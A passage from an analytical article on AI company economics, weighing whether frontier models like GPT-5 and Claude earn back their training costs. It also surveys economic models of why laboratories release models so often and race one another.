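| Free users' inference counted as advertising | $5 billion | $0.95 billion | 5 months |
| Microsoft's net share subtracted | $5 billion | $0.34 billion | 15 months |
| Microsoft's full 20 percent subtracted | $5 billion | $0.20 billion | 25 months |
| Half the research credited to later models | $2.5 billion | $0.50 billion | 5 months |
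| Audited accounts for 2025 | $5.5 billion | $0.64 billion | 9 months |

Most of these changes leave the payback period longer than four months, but combining two of the favorable ones would make it shorter. For example, if free use counts as advertising and half the research serves later models, GPT-5 repaid its cost in less than three months.

Sevilla and colleagues tried moving the end date as well. If GPT-5.2 counts as part of the same product, gross profit by early March 2026 reaches about $4 billion, but the extra research takes the cost above $7 billion. They thought three more months might close the gap, but at the $0.7 billion a month OpenAI was then earning, it would have taken more than four. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 on 5 March, the day before Sevilla and colleagues published the revision.

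### The claim that companies sell inference at a loss

For years, Zitron made a stronger claim. In September 2025 he wrote in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* that "it is not profitable to provide model inference", and that the average user costs far more in computing than the company earns from them. An earlier piece, *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024*, makes the same claim about OpenAI's paying subscribers. If this were true, no model could ever pay back, however long it stayed on top, because each sale would add to the loss. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* explains that a company that loses money on each customer goes bankrupt faster as it grows, while one that makes money on each customer can eventually grow large enough to cover its research.

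Zitron's best evidence came from documents about OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They showed that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference there in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft's 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue came to $866 million, from which Zitron estimated that OpenAI's revenue was at least $4.33 billion. On those numbers, OpenAI was spending two dollars on inference for every dollar it took in.

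Zitron's revenue figure was far too low. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* explains that the $866 million is what Microsoft kept after sending OpenAI its share, so dividing it by 20 percent gives only a minimum. Zitron did label his figure a minimum and mentioned that royalties might be missing, but he also wrote that he could not see how OpenAI would reach $13 billion for the year. The audited accounts show that it did. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* points out that he was still calling $13 billion very unlikely in April 2026.

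The inference figure is harder to reconcile with the accounts. OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion in 2025 for serving customers, 81 percent of its total spending in that category, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. It paid Microsoft another $0.57 billion for marketing and administration. Together, these payments for twelve months are $2 billion less than the inference bill that Zitron reported for nine. If both sets of documents are right, OpenAI recorded at least $2 billion of that inference as research. This is plausible, because researchers run models constantly to test them and to generate training data. In that case, the Azure total cannot be compared with sales as though customers had used all of it.

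OpenAI's gross margin was 28 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025, as Obsolete calculated from the accounts. These margins could leave out some of the cost of serving free users, if OpenAI counted it as marketing. But even if all $5.73 billion of its 2025 marketing expense was inference for free users, serving people would have cost OpenAI $13.23 billion, about 1 percent more than its revenue. Paying customers would still have covered nearly all the computing for themselves and for the hundreds of millions of people who paid nothing. This assumption is much too harsh, since the marketing expense must include advertisements and salespeople, and only $0.53 billion of it went to Microsoft.

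A reader of Obsolete's article asked where the wear on the chips appears in these accounts. OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, so its rent should cover that wear. Zitron would reply that OpenAI's rent is discounted and that the cloud companies have yet to show a profit on the business. If he is right, Microsoft and other suppliers are bearing part of the loss, and OpenAI's margin would shrink once they charged full price.

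The prices that independent cloud companies charge also suggest that AI companies sell inference for more than it costs. These cloud companies run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for about $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, according to *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*. They have little reason to sell at a loss, and the leading American companies were charging up to $5 and $25 for models that were not much better. The comparison is rough because the American models may be far larger. One reader who replied to the article estimated that output tokens from the biggest models could cost 20 to 100 times as much to produce as DeepSeek's. But the same reader estimated that input for a model of that size costs around $1 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged $5 for Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, the profit disappears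 only on requests of around a million tokens.

A milder form of Zitron's claim is still plausible. The research firm FutureSearch had predicted that OpenAI's margins would stay above 50 percent through 2025. It later found that the average margin across all models did, because customers moved to cheaper older models and large companies signed contracts, but that margins on the newest models were lower than it had predicted. If that is right, a flagship repays its cost more slowly than OpenAI's average margin suggests. But FutureSearch relies partly on the GPT-5 study's 30 percent figure, which is weak evidence about the newest models because it also covers free users and old models. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that companies now subsidize their prices, as Amazon once did to win customers, and will have to widen their margins once they have public shareholders.

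### When a loss on one model is worth taking

Sevilla and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 was a mistake. A model that loses money can still show that its maker is improving. That attracts customers and helps the maker raise money for the next model, which may earn far more. Investors often accept losses from young technology companies. Uber, for example, lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. Sevilla and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI could earn between $2 billion and $15 billion a year by advertising to ChatGPT's free users.

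Growth helps only if research spending grows more slowly than profit. If both triple, the next model will have recovered the same share of its cost after ten months. In OpenAI's audited accounts, research cost 7.4 times gross profit in 2024 and 3.4 times in 2025. The ratio fell quickly, but the company still needed investors to cover the difference.

Zitron's argument now depends mainly on those investors. In *Running Dry*, Zitron (2026) expects the industry to fail when outside money stops coming. He cites an October 2026 funding round in which OpenAI sought $30 billion and raised $11 billion. He also notes that OpenAI spent $12.1 billion on research and serving customers in the first quarter of 2026, against revenue of $5.7 billion. But by his own figures, OpenAI held more than $73 billion at the end of March and has since received $65 billion from Amazon and SoftBank. The new round brings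 the total to about $149 billion. Cape Fear Advisors cites projections that OpenAI will use up $25 billion to $27 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion to $63 billion in 2027. At that rate, it could operate through 2027 without raising more.

Anthropic is a harder case for the view because its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Zitron (2026) counters in *Exit Liquidity* that those months will be the company's best, because it has since taken on more than $430 billion of commitments it cannot cancel. He quotes the economist Paul Kedrosky, who also expects the business to need far more capital from now on.

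*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* accepts that a single company may have to keep training new models just to hold its place, but argues that this cannot be true of the whole industry. If no company could afford the next generation, the current models would stay on sale indefinitely and have years to repay their cost. However, the prices of DeepSeek's model suggest that profit margins would shrink during those years. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, and competition then pushes its price toward the cost of inference. A company whose flagship had stopped improving would face open-weight models of similar quality within months, so it would earn much less on each sale.

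## The view that each release pays for itself

OpenAI and Anthropic keep training new models because open-weight models threaten a company whose flagship has stopped improving. Their chief executives argue that each model earns back what it cost, and that the companies still report losses because they are already paying for successors that cost several times more.

### Each model as its own company

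The usual form of the argument comes from two podcast interviews Dario Amodei gave in the summer of 2025. The first, with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, came out on 30 July (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). A week later Amodei repeated it to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on Cheeky Pint.

Kantrowitz, who expected Anthropic to lose about $3 billion that year, had asked when it would become profitable. Amodei answered with an imaginary company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and takes in $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a second model for $1 billion, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third.

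| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result for the year | Eventual profit on the model trained that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion | $1 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | $10 billion, if it also doubles its money |

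By the end of 2025 the company has lost $8.9 billion. The two models it has sold made a profit of $1.1 billion, so the whole loss comes from the third, which has cost $10 billion and is not yet on sale. Amodei suggested thinking of "each model as a venture" and stressed that the figures were not Anthropic's.

Foundamental's *Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?* (2025), a critique by a venture investor, accepts that a model is a project with an end date and should have its own accounts. Critics instead dispute whether real models earn as much as Amodei's hypothetical ones.

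His 2025 example leaves out the cost of inference. A model that cost $100 million and sells $200 million of services covers its cost only if the gross margin is at least 50 percent. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Anthropic was projecting a 40 percent margin for 2025, at which the same model would lose $20 million. Tunguz puts Anthropic's 2024 gross margin at minus 94 percent, meaning it spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of sales, and at that margin no model could have repaid any of its training cost.

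Amodei made the argument again in February 2026, this time including inference, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion the next year, with $1 billion of inference cost. The model makes $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor and loses $7 billion. The model would repay its training cost at any gross margin above 25 percent, compared with 50 percent in the earlier version, but only because Amodei raised revenue from twice the training cost to four times. He gave no evidence for either multiple.

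Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that the argument holds only if each model brings in about twice its cost and customers value each improvement enough to keep that ratio when the cost rises tenfold. On the second condition, Amodei argues that businesses pay for skill in a way that consumers don't. He told Kantrowitz that if a chatbot's biochemistry improved from undergraduate to graduate level, perhaps 1 percent of consumers would care, but a drug company such as Pfizer might pay ten times as much. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, slightly more than tenfold a year. That supports the revenue half of the example but doesn't show what the models behind the revenue cost.

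Amodei's figures make sense only if "model" means a generation, which is a base model together with all the releases that a company builds on it. He gives each model a full year of sales, and Foundamental reports that he told Collison a model pays back in nine to twelve months. But flagships now last about eight weeks, and a typical version earns the equivalent of only six to eight months of early sales over its whole life. A generation can pay for itself even if some of its releases do not, and an update that costs little can pay back quickly even if its base model never does.

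The result also depends on what the training cost includes. Final training runs were about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and training computing in 2024. If Amodei's $1 billion covers only the final run, and the same ratio holds, developing the model cost about $10 billion, which is $7 billion more than its gross profit of $3 billion. If the $1 billion already includes the experiments, the gross profit still covers the cost, as in his example.

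### Altman's version

Sam Altman made a similar claim to reporters at a dinner in San Francisco in August 2025. "We're profitable on inference," he said (quoted in Willison, 2025), adding that OpenAI would be very profitable without training costs. He expected OpenAI always to be training the next model, but thought it could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it had to. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, took this to mean that OpenAI would survive if investors cut off its funding and it stopped training that day.

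The audited accounts for 2025 fit the first half of Altman's claim, since they imply a gross margin of 43 percent, but they don't fit the second half. Marketing and the cost of serving customers together slightly exceeded revenue that year, so OpenAI would have made a small loss even if it had spent nothing on research. It could probably have spent less on marketing, though, if it had given up on new models.

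Altman later forecast that inference would become a larger and larger part of OpenAI's computing until it "subsumes the training expense", according to Search Engine Journal. He was responding to an interviewer's question about reports that OpenAI would lose some $120 billion before becoming profitable in 2028 or 2029. He said that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so much.

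### Half the computing pays for the other half

Altman's forecast relies on the steady-state argument, which concerns a company whose spending has stopped growing. At a gross margin of 50 percent, every dollar spent on serving customers brings in two dollars of revenue. A company that spends $5 billion on inference therefore has revenue of $10 billion, which pays for the inference and another $5 billion of research. If it spends the same amounts every year, its revenue from inference can cover both indefinitely.

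Now suppose the company triples its computing every year and wants to spend as much on research this year as it will spend on serving customers next year. This year, inference still costs $5 billion and revenue is still $10 billion. Next year's inference will cost $15 billion, so this year's research must also cost $15 billion, and the company loses $10 billion. The model now on sale cost $5 billion to develop last year and earns $5 billion in gross profit this year, so it breaks even as before.

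The table shows the company's profit or loss for the year, in billions of dollars, at three gross margins. Inference costs $5 billion in every case. The bottom row shows the profit on the model currently on sale, which does not depend on how fast spending grows.

| Yearly growth in computing | Research for the next model | Result at 50% margin | Result at 67% margin | Result at 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
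| None | 5 | 0 | +5 | +15 |
| Twofold | 10 | −5 | 0 | +10 |
| Threefold | 15 | −10 | −5 | +5 |
| Fourfold | 20 | −15 | −10 | 0 |
| Profit on the current model | | 0 | +5 | +15 |

If inference costs S and the gross margin is m, gross profit is S × m/(1 − m). Research costs gS, where g is the yearly growth factor in spending, so the company breaks even when m = g/(1 + g). If spending triples each year, the company needs a margin of 75 percent, and if it quadruples, 80 percent. At the tenfold growth in Amodei's example, it needs 91 percent, so his hypothetical company would almost certainly lose money.

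OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. OpenAI needed a 75 percent margin in 2025 but fell far short and lost a lot of money. Anthropic needs 80 percent, which is within the range of estimates of its 2026 margin. According to Lorica, Anthropic made an operating profit of 8 percent in the second quarter, after paying for training. The formula leaves out salaries and marketing, so it should make both companies look better off than they are, but it ranks them correctly. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Tunguz quotes, says that $10 of inference capacity brings Anthropic as much as $50 of revenue and that the company can spend the difference on training.

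### The guess about demand

Amodei described his own version of the steady state to Patel. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half goes to inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half goes to training, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. That implies a gross margin of 67 percent before training costs.

Amodei explained losses in this model as mistakes about demand. A company has to order its computing a year or more ahead, and customer demand then determines how much of it goes to inference. If demand is higher than expected, research gets less computing and profit rises. If demand is lower, chips meant for inference go to research, and the company trains a better model at a loss. By his figures, the company breaks even when inference takes up $33 billion of the $100 billion, so demand can fall a third short of the plan before the profit disappears. At $20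 billion, the company loses $40 billion. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei saying that he ordered less computing than he might have because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 only partly fits this account. It underestimated demand, which by Amodei's account should have made it more profitable. Instead it had to buy expensive computing at the last minute, and its gross margin fell from 40 percent to 33 percent, against a target of 46 percent. *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, cites those figures to question the 67 percent margin that Amodei assumes. It argues that no AI company sets its own margin, because a richer rival could cut prices. Google, for example, has other income and builds more of its own technology, so it could push Anthropic's margin down to 30 percent and leave it too little money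 to train the next model. In Amodei's example, a 30 percent margin would turn the $50 billion profit into a loss of about $29 billion.

So far, Anthropic's results support Amodei, since even the lowest of the common figures for its 2026 margin is close to his 67 percent. But the newsletter's warning is about what a rival could do later, and one good year doesn't rule that out.

Patel also questioned the assumption of a half-and-half split, asking why any company would stop at half if research is so productive. Amodei answered that a model improves with the logarithm of the computing spent on it, so each further dollar adds less. Raising research from 50 to 70 percent of a $100 billion budget gives it 1.4 times as much computing and produces a slightly better model, but the extra $20 billion might earn more from serving customers. He added that a company would have no revenue with which to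 raise money if it spent everything on training, and would soon lose its customers if it spent everything on inference.

### Whether spending can level off

On this view, a company makes a profit once its spending stops multiplying. Patel doubted that any company could let that happen, telling Amodei that without a next model it would have about two months of profit before it lost its lead and its margins. Amodei replied that growth in computing, now threefold a year, has to slow eventually because the world economy will not grow that fast, even if AI raises economic growth to 10 or 20 percent. By then, he expects three or four companies to share the market, as they do in cloud computing, because entering it costs so much. He pointed to the Cournot equilibrium, a standard result in economics in which a few firms that each choose how much to produce settle at prices above cost.

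Patel noted that the industry already had three leading firms and they were not making a profit. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a company earns a margin only because its model is better than the alternatives, so it must keep improving the model forever, even after spending levels off. Amodei accepts that research would continue at a constant level. His argument requires that level to preserve a lead that customers will pay for, and he supports this mainly by pointing out that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things.

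Rivals also affect when the levelling off can start. According to MBI Deep Dives, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and $65 billion in 2027, about $44 billion more than it had previously expected. The newsletter argues that if one competitor spends $100 billion, the others have to come close to that or fall behind. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Amodei spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" in the interview with Patel. SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to put its higher margins into new models that extend its lead.

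Anthropic's operating profit in 2026 weakens one common version of the objection, that profit can appear only when spending stops growing, because its spending was still growing fast. Kirk's *Unit economics vs. the singularity* attributes the profit to revenue growing faster than all the company's costs. A company can sustain this as long as its margin and sales hold up, and both depend on staying ahead of competitors.

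### Staying ahead as the business

Nicolas defends frequent releases on different grounds, accepting that individual models lose their value quickly. Nicolas grants that any given level of ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year and that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Cheap models can match a flagship quickly. Tunguz reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash equals Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released only in May 2026, on a widely used index of test scores at 3 to 10 percent of the cost.

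Nicolas argues that none of this hurts a company that keeps releasing better models. By the time an open model catches up, Anthropic or OpenAI has a better one, and the best model commands the higher price. Closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open ones on OpenRouter in October 2026, up from 4.3 times in January. Anthropic and OpenAI together take 86 percent of companies' spending on AI, up from 67 percent a year earlier. On this view, customers are paying for access to whichever model is best that month, so it makes little sense to ask whether any single release paid for itself.

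The comparison also sets a higher standard for the companies. A newspaper's reporters are a running cost, and it cannot count their pay as an investment in future issues. If a company has to keep training models to hold its customers, then training is a running cost too, and the company's yearly gross profit has to cover it. In his accounts, Amodei treats the $10 billion model as the founding of a new and larger business. The $10 billion is an investment in growth only to the extent that existing sales would hold up without the new model. If they would vanish in two months, as Patel suggested, much of the money goes to keeping the business the company already has.

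The premium is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it covers the extra computing that larger models need. Not every release renews the lead, either. Tunguz found that large improvements in the best available model arrived about three and a half months apart, and open models need four months to catch up, so the leaders are only narrowly staying ahead.

Foundamental doubts that a lead of this kind is worth much. Amodei had compared AI models to new drugs, which also cost a great deal to develop before they earn anything. But a patent keeps a drug company's competitors out for 10 to 20 years, while a rival laboratory can match a new model within about six months. Foundamental thinks airlines are a better comparison, because they also buy expensive equipment that goes out of date and sell to customers who compare prices. Kirk thinks that if progress slowed and AI companies had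 to compete on price, their profits might look like those of electricity companies, which Kirk puts at about 3 percent.

When Kantrowitz raised open models, Amodei called them a "red herring" because someone still has to pay to run them and because what matters is whether a model is better. That is reasonable while the lead lasts. But in his example, the $1 billion model earns its $2 billion over a year. If sales come evenly, the company has taken in about $0.67 billion when an open model matches its model after four months, which is less than the training cost even if inference is free.

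### Returns that the sales figures miss

Defenders of frequent releases add that a model's own sales understate its value to its maker, because part of the research behind it carries over to the next model. Amodei told Kantrowitz that every new version of Claude has improvements in its design, data and training methods, and many of those will stay useful. But crediting them to the old model only moves part of its cost to the next one. If OpenAI charges half of GPT-5's estimated $5 billion development bill to GPT-6, then GPT-6 starts $2.5 billion behind, and the transfer helps only if later models earn enough to cover it. Some of what a company learns also soon benefits its rivals. Patel remarked that few technologies spread as fast as new methods in AI.

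Smaller models provide a more direct return. A company can distill a cheap model from its flagship and sell it long after the flagship has lost its lead. Suppose the flagship costs $2 billion and earns $1.5 billion of gross profit, while the small model costs $0.1 billion and adds $0.8 billion. Together they pay back their cost, although the flagship alone does not. But once a model is on sale, competitors can distill it too, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. Kirk notes that such copying costs a fraction of what training a frontier model does, and that the copier can then undercut the original.

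Customers who stay bring in more than their first purchase, but the evidence on whether they stay is mixed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on tests halves in six to twelve months, but argues that switching costs last. Its main example is Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion and 54 percent of the market for coding tools in large companies. Those companies had built it into the systems that test and deploy their software, and changing the underlying model would not dislodge it.

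Others see very little customer loyalty. Foundamental designed its software so that it could switch AI suppliers quickly. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that a company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. In the same article, Matt Rogers, who runs the recycling-appliance maker Mill, calls the risk of large customers moving to cheaper models "existential".

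Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 was a small test of whether customers leave when a company's models lose ground. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had slipped relative to OpenAI's, and that customers disliked several of them. Revenue still rose 45 percent on the previous quarter, which he considers slow for Anthropic, so customers did not leave in large numbers. But *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so the customers who stay expect a steady supply of new ones.

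The most important return on a model may be its help in building the next one, which does not appear as a sale. Amodei told Kantrowitz that coding was an attractive market partly because models that are good at coding help Anthropic to develop the next model. PitchBook reports that Anthropic merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude. In Mowshowitz's reading of the company's 2026 prospectus, the core of Anthropic's plan is to use its models to build their successors, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

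This is a strong reason to train better models but a weak reason to release them. A company can use a model internally without selling it, and Kirk expects Anthropic to do this with its best model. Selling the model even takes chips away from the researchers. Releasing it does bring in money for the next round and shows the company where demand is. Amodei says Anthropic put more effort into coding after it saw how quickly programmers adopted an earlier model. But if OpenAI and Google speed up their research in the same way, each company gets better models faster and none gains on the others.

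### When one model disappoints

In Amodei's account, one failed model can lose more than all the earlier ones earned in profit, because each model costs so much more than the last. In his 2025 example, the first two models earn a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the $10 billion model were no better than its predecessor and brought in the same $2 billion, it would lose $8 billion, about seven times that profit. The risk is smaller when costs grow more slowly. If costs tripled with each model and every model brought in twice its cost, the profits from a long run of past models would add up to about half the cost of the newest one.

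In the first interview, Amodei called this a one-time "boondoggle" and expected the industry's profits to return afterwards to their earlier level. He also put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 to 25 percent. Sixteen months later, they have not stopped. If we take those odds as the odds that the third model fails, and assume it otherwise earns twice its cost, the average outcome is a gain of $5.5 billion to $6.4 billion. An investor with money in many ventures would take that bet, but a company that has to borrow or raise the $10 billion may not survive if the model fails.

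Profit is less certain to return to its old level than he suggests, because open models would soon push prices down. The company would also still owe what it had promised to spend on computing. Amodei told Patel that a company would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for a huge rise in demand in 2027 and the rise came in 2028 instead. Anthropic has since committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

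## The view that many releases are answers to rivals or advertising

Some launches make more sense as moves against competitors or as publicity than as bets on the model's own sales, which is how Amodei's accounts treat them. A new model can take customers from a rival, which economists call business stealing, and this adds more to its maker's profit than to the industry's. A launch can also convince investors or buyers that a company is strong when they have no good way to check, and economists call spending for this purpose signalling. Either effect can lead a sensible company to release a model that leaves the industry as a whole worse off.

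### Customers taken from rivals

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) explains why business stealing draws too many firms into a market. Releasing an AI model resembles entering a market, because the company pays a fixed cost and then competes for sales. In the paper's basic model, every firm pays the same set-up cost and sells the same product at a price above its running cost. A new firm counts all its sales as a gain, including those it takes from other firms.

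In one of their examples, three firms would be best for society, but seven enter. With three firms, each earns four times its set-up cost. A fourth would still earn about 2.6 times its set-up cost, so it enters, and others follow until the seventh only just breaks even. In units of one firm's set-up cost, the firms' combined profit falls from 9 to 0, while customers gain 6.5 from lower prices. Society therefore loses 2.5, about 8 percent of the most the market could be worth.

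The result depends on prices staying above running costs. If competition pushed prices down to cost, a firm would lose no profit when a customer left, and the right number of firms would enter. AI companies charge far more than running costs. At a gross margin of 65 percent or more, Anthropic loses a lot of profit when a customer moves from Claude to ChatGPT.

Aghion and Howitt (1990), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, applied the idea to a whole economy that grows through a series of inventions. Each inventor makes the previous product obsolete and ignores its owner's loss, so firms tend to innovate too often. Their improvements also tend to be too small, which partly offsets the frequency. But inventors ignore the help their work gives to later inventors too, so growth in the model can be too fast or too slow.

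### The race to be first

In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modeled several firms racing for the same invention. Each firm pays a sum at the start that sets its chance of success per year, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward.

Suppose the reward is worth V, the yearly interest rate is r, one firm succeeds at rate h a year, and its rivals together succeed at rate H. The firm can expect Vh/(r + H + h), and all the firms together can expect V(h + H)/(r + H + h). If the firm spends a little more and raises h, its own expected reward grows 1 + H/r times as much as the combined reward. With interest at 10 percent and two rivals that would each take about a year on average, H is 2 and the ratio is 21. Nearly all of the firm's gain comes from beating its rivals, because the firms together gain only from getting the reward sooner, which is worth little over a few months.

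Loury concluded that too many firms join the race and that each spends more than would be best for everyone. He also found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, because it is more likely to waste its upfront payment. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reversed this second finding by assuming that firms pay for research month by month until one wins. A crowded race ends sooner, so each firm expects to pay for fewer months and can afford to spend more per month.

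A final training run resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model, but most development money goes on experiments and salaries, which are closer to the ongoing spending in Lee and Wilde's model. If Lee and Wilde's model fits better, a fourth strong competitor would lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each to spend more.

Both models exaggerate the pressure because no AI company wins permanently. Coming first brings a few months of higher sales, and a company that comes second can still sell its model and use much of its research in the next one.

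### The interval that suits the whole industry

The imaginary company releases a model every √(2F/d) months, where F is the release cost and d is how much its monthly profit falls with each month the model ages. If rivals pick up a share s of that lost profit, the industry as a whole loses only (1 − s)d. The best interval for the industry is therefore

T = √(2F/((1 − s)d))

If F is $2 billion, d is $0.25 billion and the share s is 0.75, the industry does best when each company releases a model every eight months, but each company on its own prefers to release one every four months. A share of 0.75 is close to the four fifths that Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter. At 0.8, the industry's best interval is nine months.

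The table gives each company's combined monthly cost of releases and ageing, in billions of dollars. The middle column assumes that rivals do not change their timing, and the last column assumes that every company uses the same interval.

| Months between releases | One company changes its interval | All companies use the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 4 | **1.00** | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
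| 8 | 1.25 | **0.50** |
| 12 | 1.67 | 0.54 |

If all the companies went from releasing a model every four months to every eight, each would save $0.13 billion a month. But then any one of them could gain a net $0.25 billion a month by going back to four, mostly by taking $0.38 billion from the others. They would all end up back at four months, and each release would still add more profit than it cost.

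The formula overstates this temptation a little, because a model ages more slowly when its rivals launch less often. If the part of the loss that goes to rivals halves when they release every eight months, d falls to about $0.16 billion, and the company's best response is to release every five months. The companies could agree to slow down, but competition authorities would probably treat that as a cartel.

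### What customers gain without paying

Customers pay less for a better model than it is worth to them, or they would not buy it. A company ignores this extra value when it plans a release, just as it ignores its rivals' losses, but the extra value is a reason to release more often. Mankiw and Whinston found the same counteracting effect when firms sell different products instead of identical ones. A new firm then adds variety, which customers value at more than they pay for it, and in some versions of their economic model too few firms enter.

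The interval formula can include customers, whose monthly benefit beyond what they pay falls by b for each month the model ages. The best interval for society is then √(2F/((1 − s)d + b)). If b equals sd, the profit that goes to rivals, this is the same four months that the company chooses. A company therefore releases too often only if it takes more from rivals than it gives customers for free.

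Zhang and colleagues estimated that, for AI models, business stealing was 0.74 times the benefit that customers received and did not pay for. This ratio depends only on market shares, provided companies set their most profitable prices. Three leading developers each had about 27 percent of the market, and free, open-weight and minor models had the other 19 percent. A leader that releases a better model takes profit from the other two, but the ratio is below one because customers who move up from the models in that 19 percent benefit without reducing either rival's profit.

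At a ratio of 0.74, the best interval for society in the imaginary example is 3.6 months, slightly shorter than the company's own. Under other assumptions about how customers respond to prices, the ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, which gives intervals of 1.7 to 3.8 months. By these estimates, companies release too often to maximize their joint profit, but slightly less often than would be best for society.

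The same researchers simulated two companies that decide each month whether to launch. They compared the result with the choices of a cartel that maximises the companies' joint profit and of a planner who also counts customers' gains. The table gives each company's releases per year. The last column shows the planner's choice with a lower value on customers' gains.

| Release cost, as a share of the market's yearly revenue | Cartel | Two competitors | Planner | Planner, lower value |
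|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, so a release costing 0.4 percent of revenue would cost about $0.4 billion, and one costing 4 percent about $4.2 billion. Competition raises the number of releases by half when they are cheap and by about 15 percent when each costs 4 percent of revenue. It doubles the number in the interval example. When a release costs between 1 and 3 percent of revenue, as a $2 billion release would, the simulation never reaches a stable result, because each company's best reply to the other keeps changing.

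The two competitors never launch in the same month. A company that gets moderately ahead of equal rivals raises its market share from 27 to 46 percent, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14 percent. Because a lead adds more market share than an equal lag takes away, the companies take turns moving ahead.

These estimates probably overstate the net benefit of frequent releases. They base the value of a better model on the choices of developers who can switch models easily. The simulation also leaves out the time customers spend testing each new version and any harm a model does to people who never bought it.

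### Models of racing laboratories

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI firms competing for a few dominant positions. Using company accounts and published deals, it estimates that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be efficient, or about three times as much where demand responds less to price.

Suppose three companies compete for a market worth $9 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each then spends $2 billion for an expected prize of $3 billion, so together they spend two thirds of what the market is worth. With five companies, the share is 80 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that the Bank's economists expect competition to push up spending and shrink the sector's total payoff after investment costs, possibly below zero.

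The working paper and Zhang and colleagues differ mainly on what the extra spending buys. If demand responds little to price, more capacity mostly moves customers between firms, but if better models are worth a lot to new users, the same spending creates value that the companies don't collect. The working paper also covers investment in data centres, much of it paid for with borrowed money, so it is weaker evidence about how often a company should launch a model.

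Competition does not always increase spending. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, models two developers that first choose how capable to make their AI systems and then set prices. It finds that competition can reduce what a developer earns from extra capability.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends Loury's race to three laboratories that share a risk of catastrophe. In the model, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats the best human experts in every field takes 18 months when the laboratories compete and 69 months under a common limit on research. At the racing speed, about nine tenths of the pressure to go faster comes from the commercial prize. The rest comes from impatience and from each laboratory bearing only part of the danger it creates.

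Gan assumed that racing laboratories would put half their computing into research, then calculated how strong the competition had to be to make them do so. The result is therefore an estimate of how much competition would explain such a speed, not a test of whether competition is the cause. The model also leaves out income from customers during the race, which is most of what matters for payback. Two of its results still apply to releases. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder, as Lee and Wilde found, and when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

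Three other papers from 2026 examine when companies would stop racing without a government forcing them to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced firms both pause while their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, but race once it is well beyond. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rivals'. If the danger is large compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop only if the others do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that in a large enough market, firms race toward artificial general intelligence even when they expect that reaching it will leave them worse off. All three papers add the risk of a shared disaster to commercial rivalry, so their results apply more to the overall speed of research than to the number of product launches.

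### A launch as proof of quality

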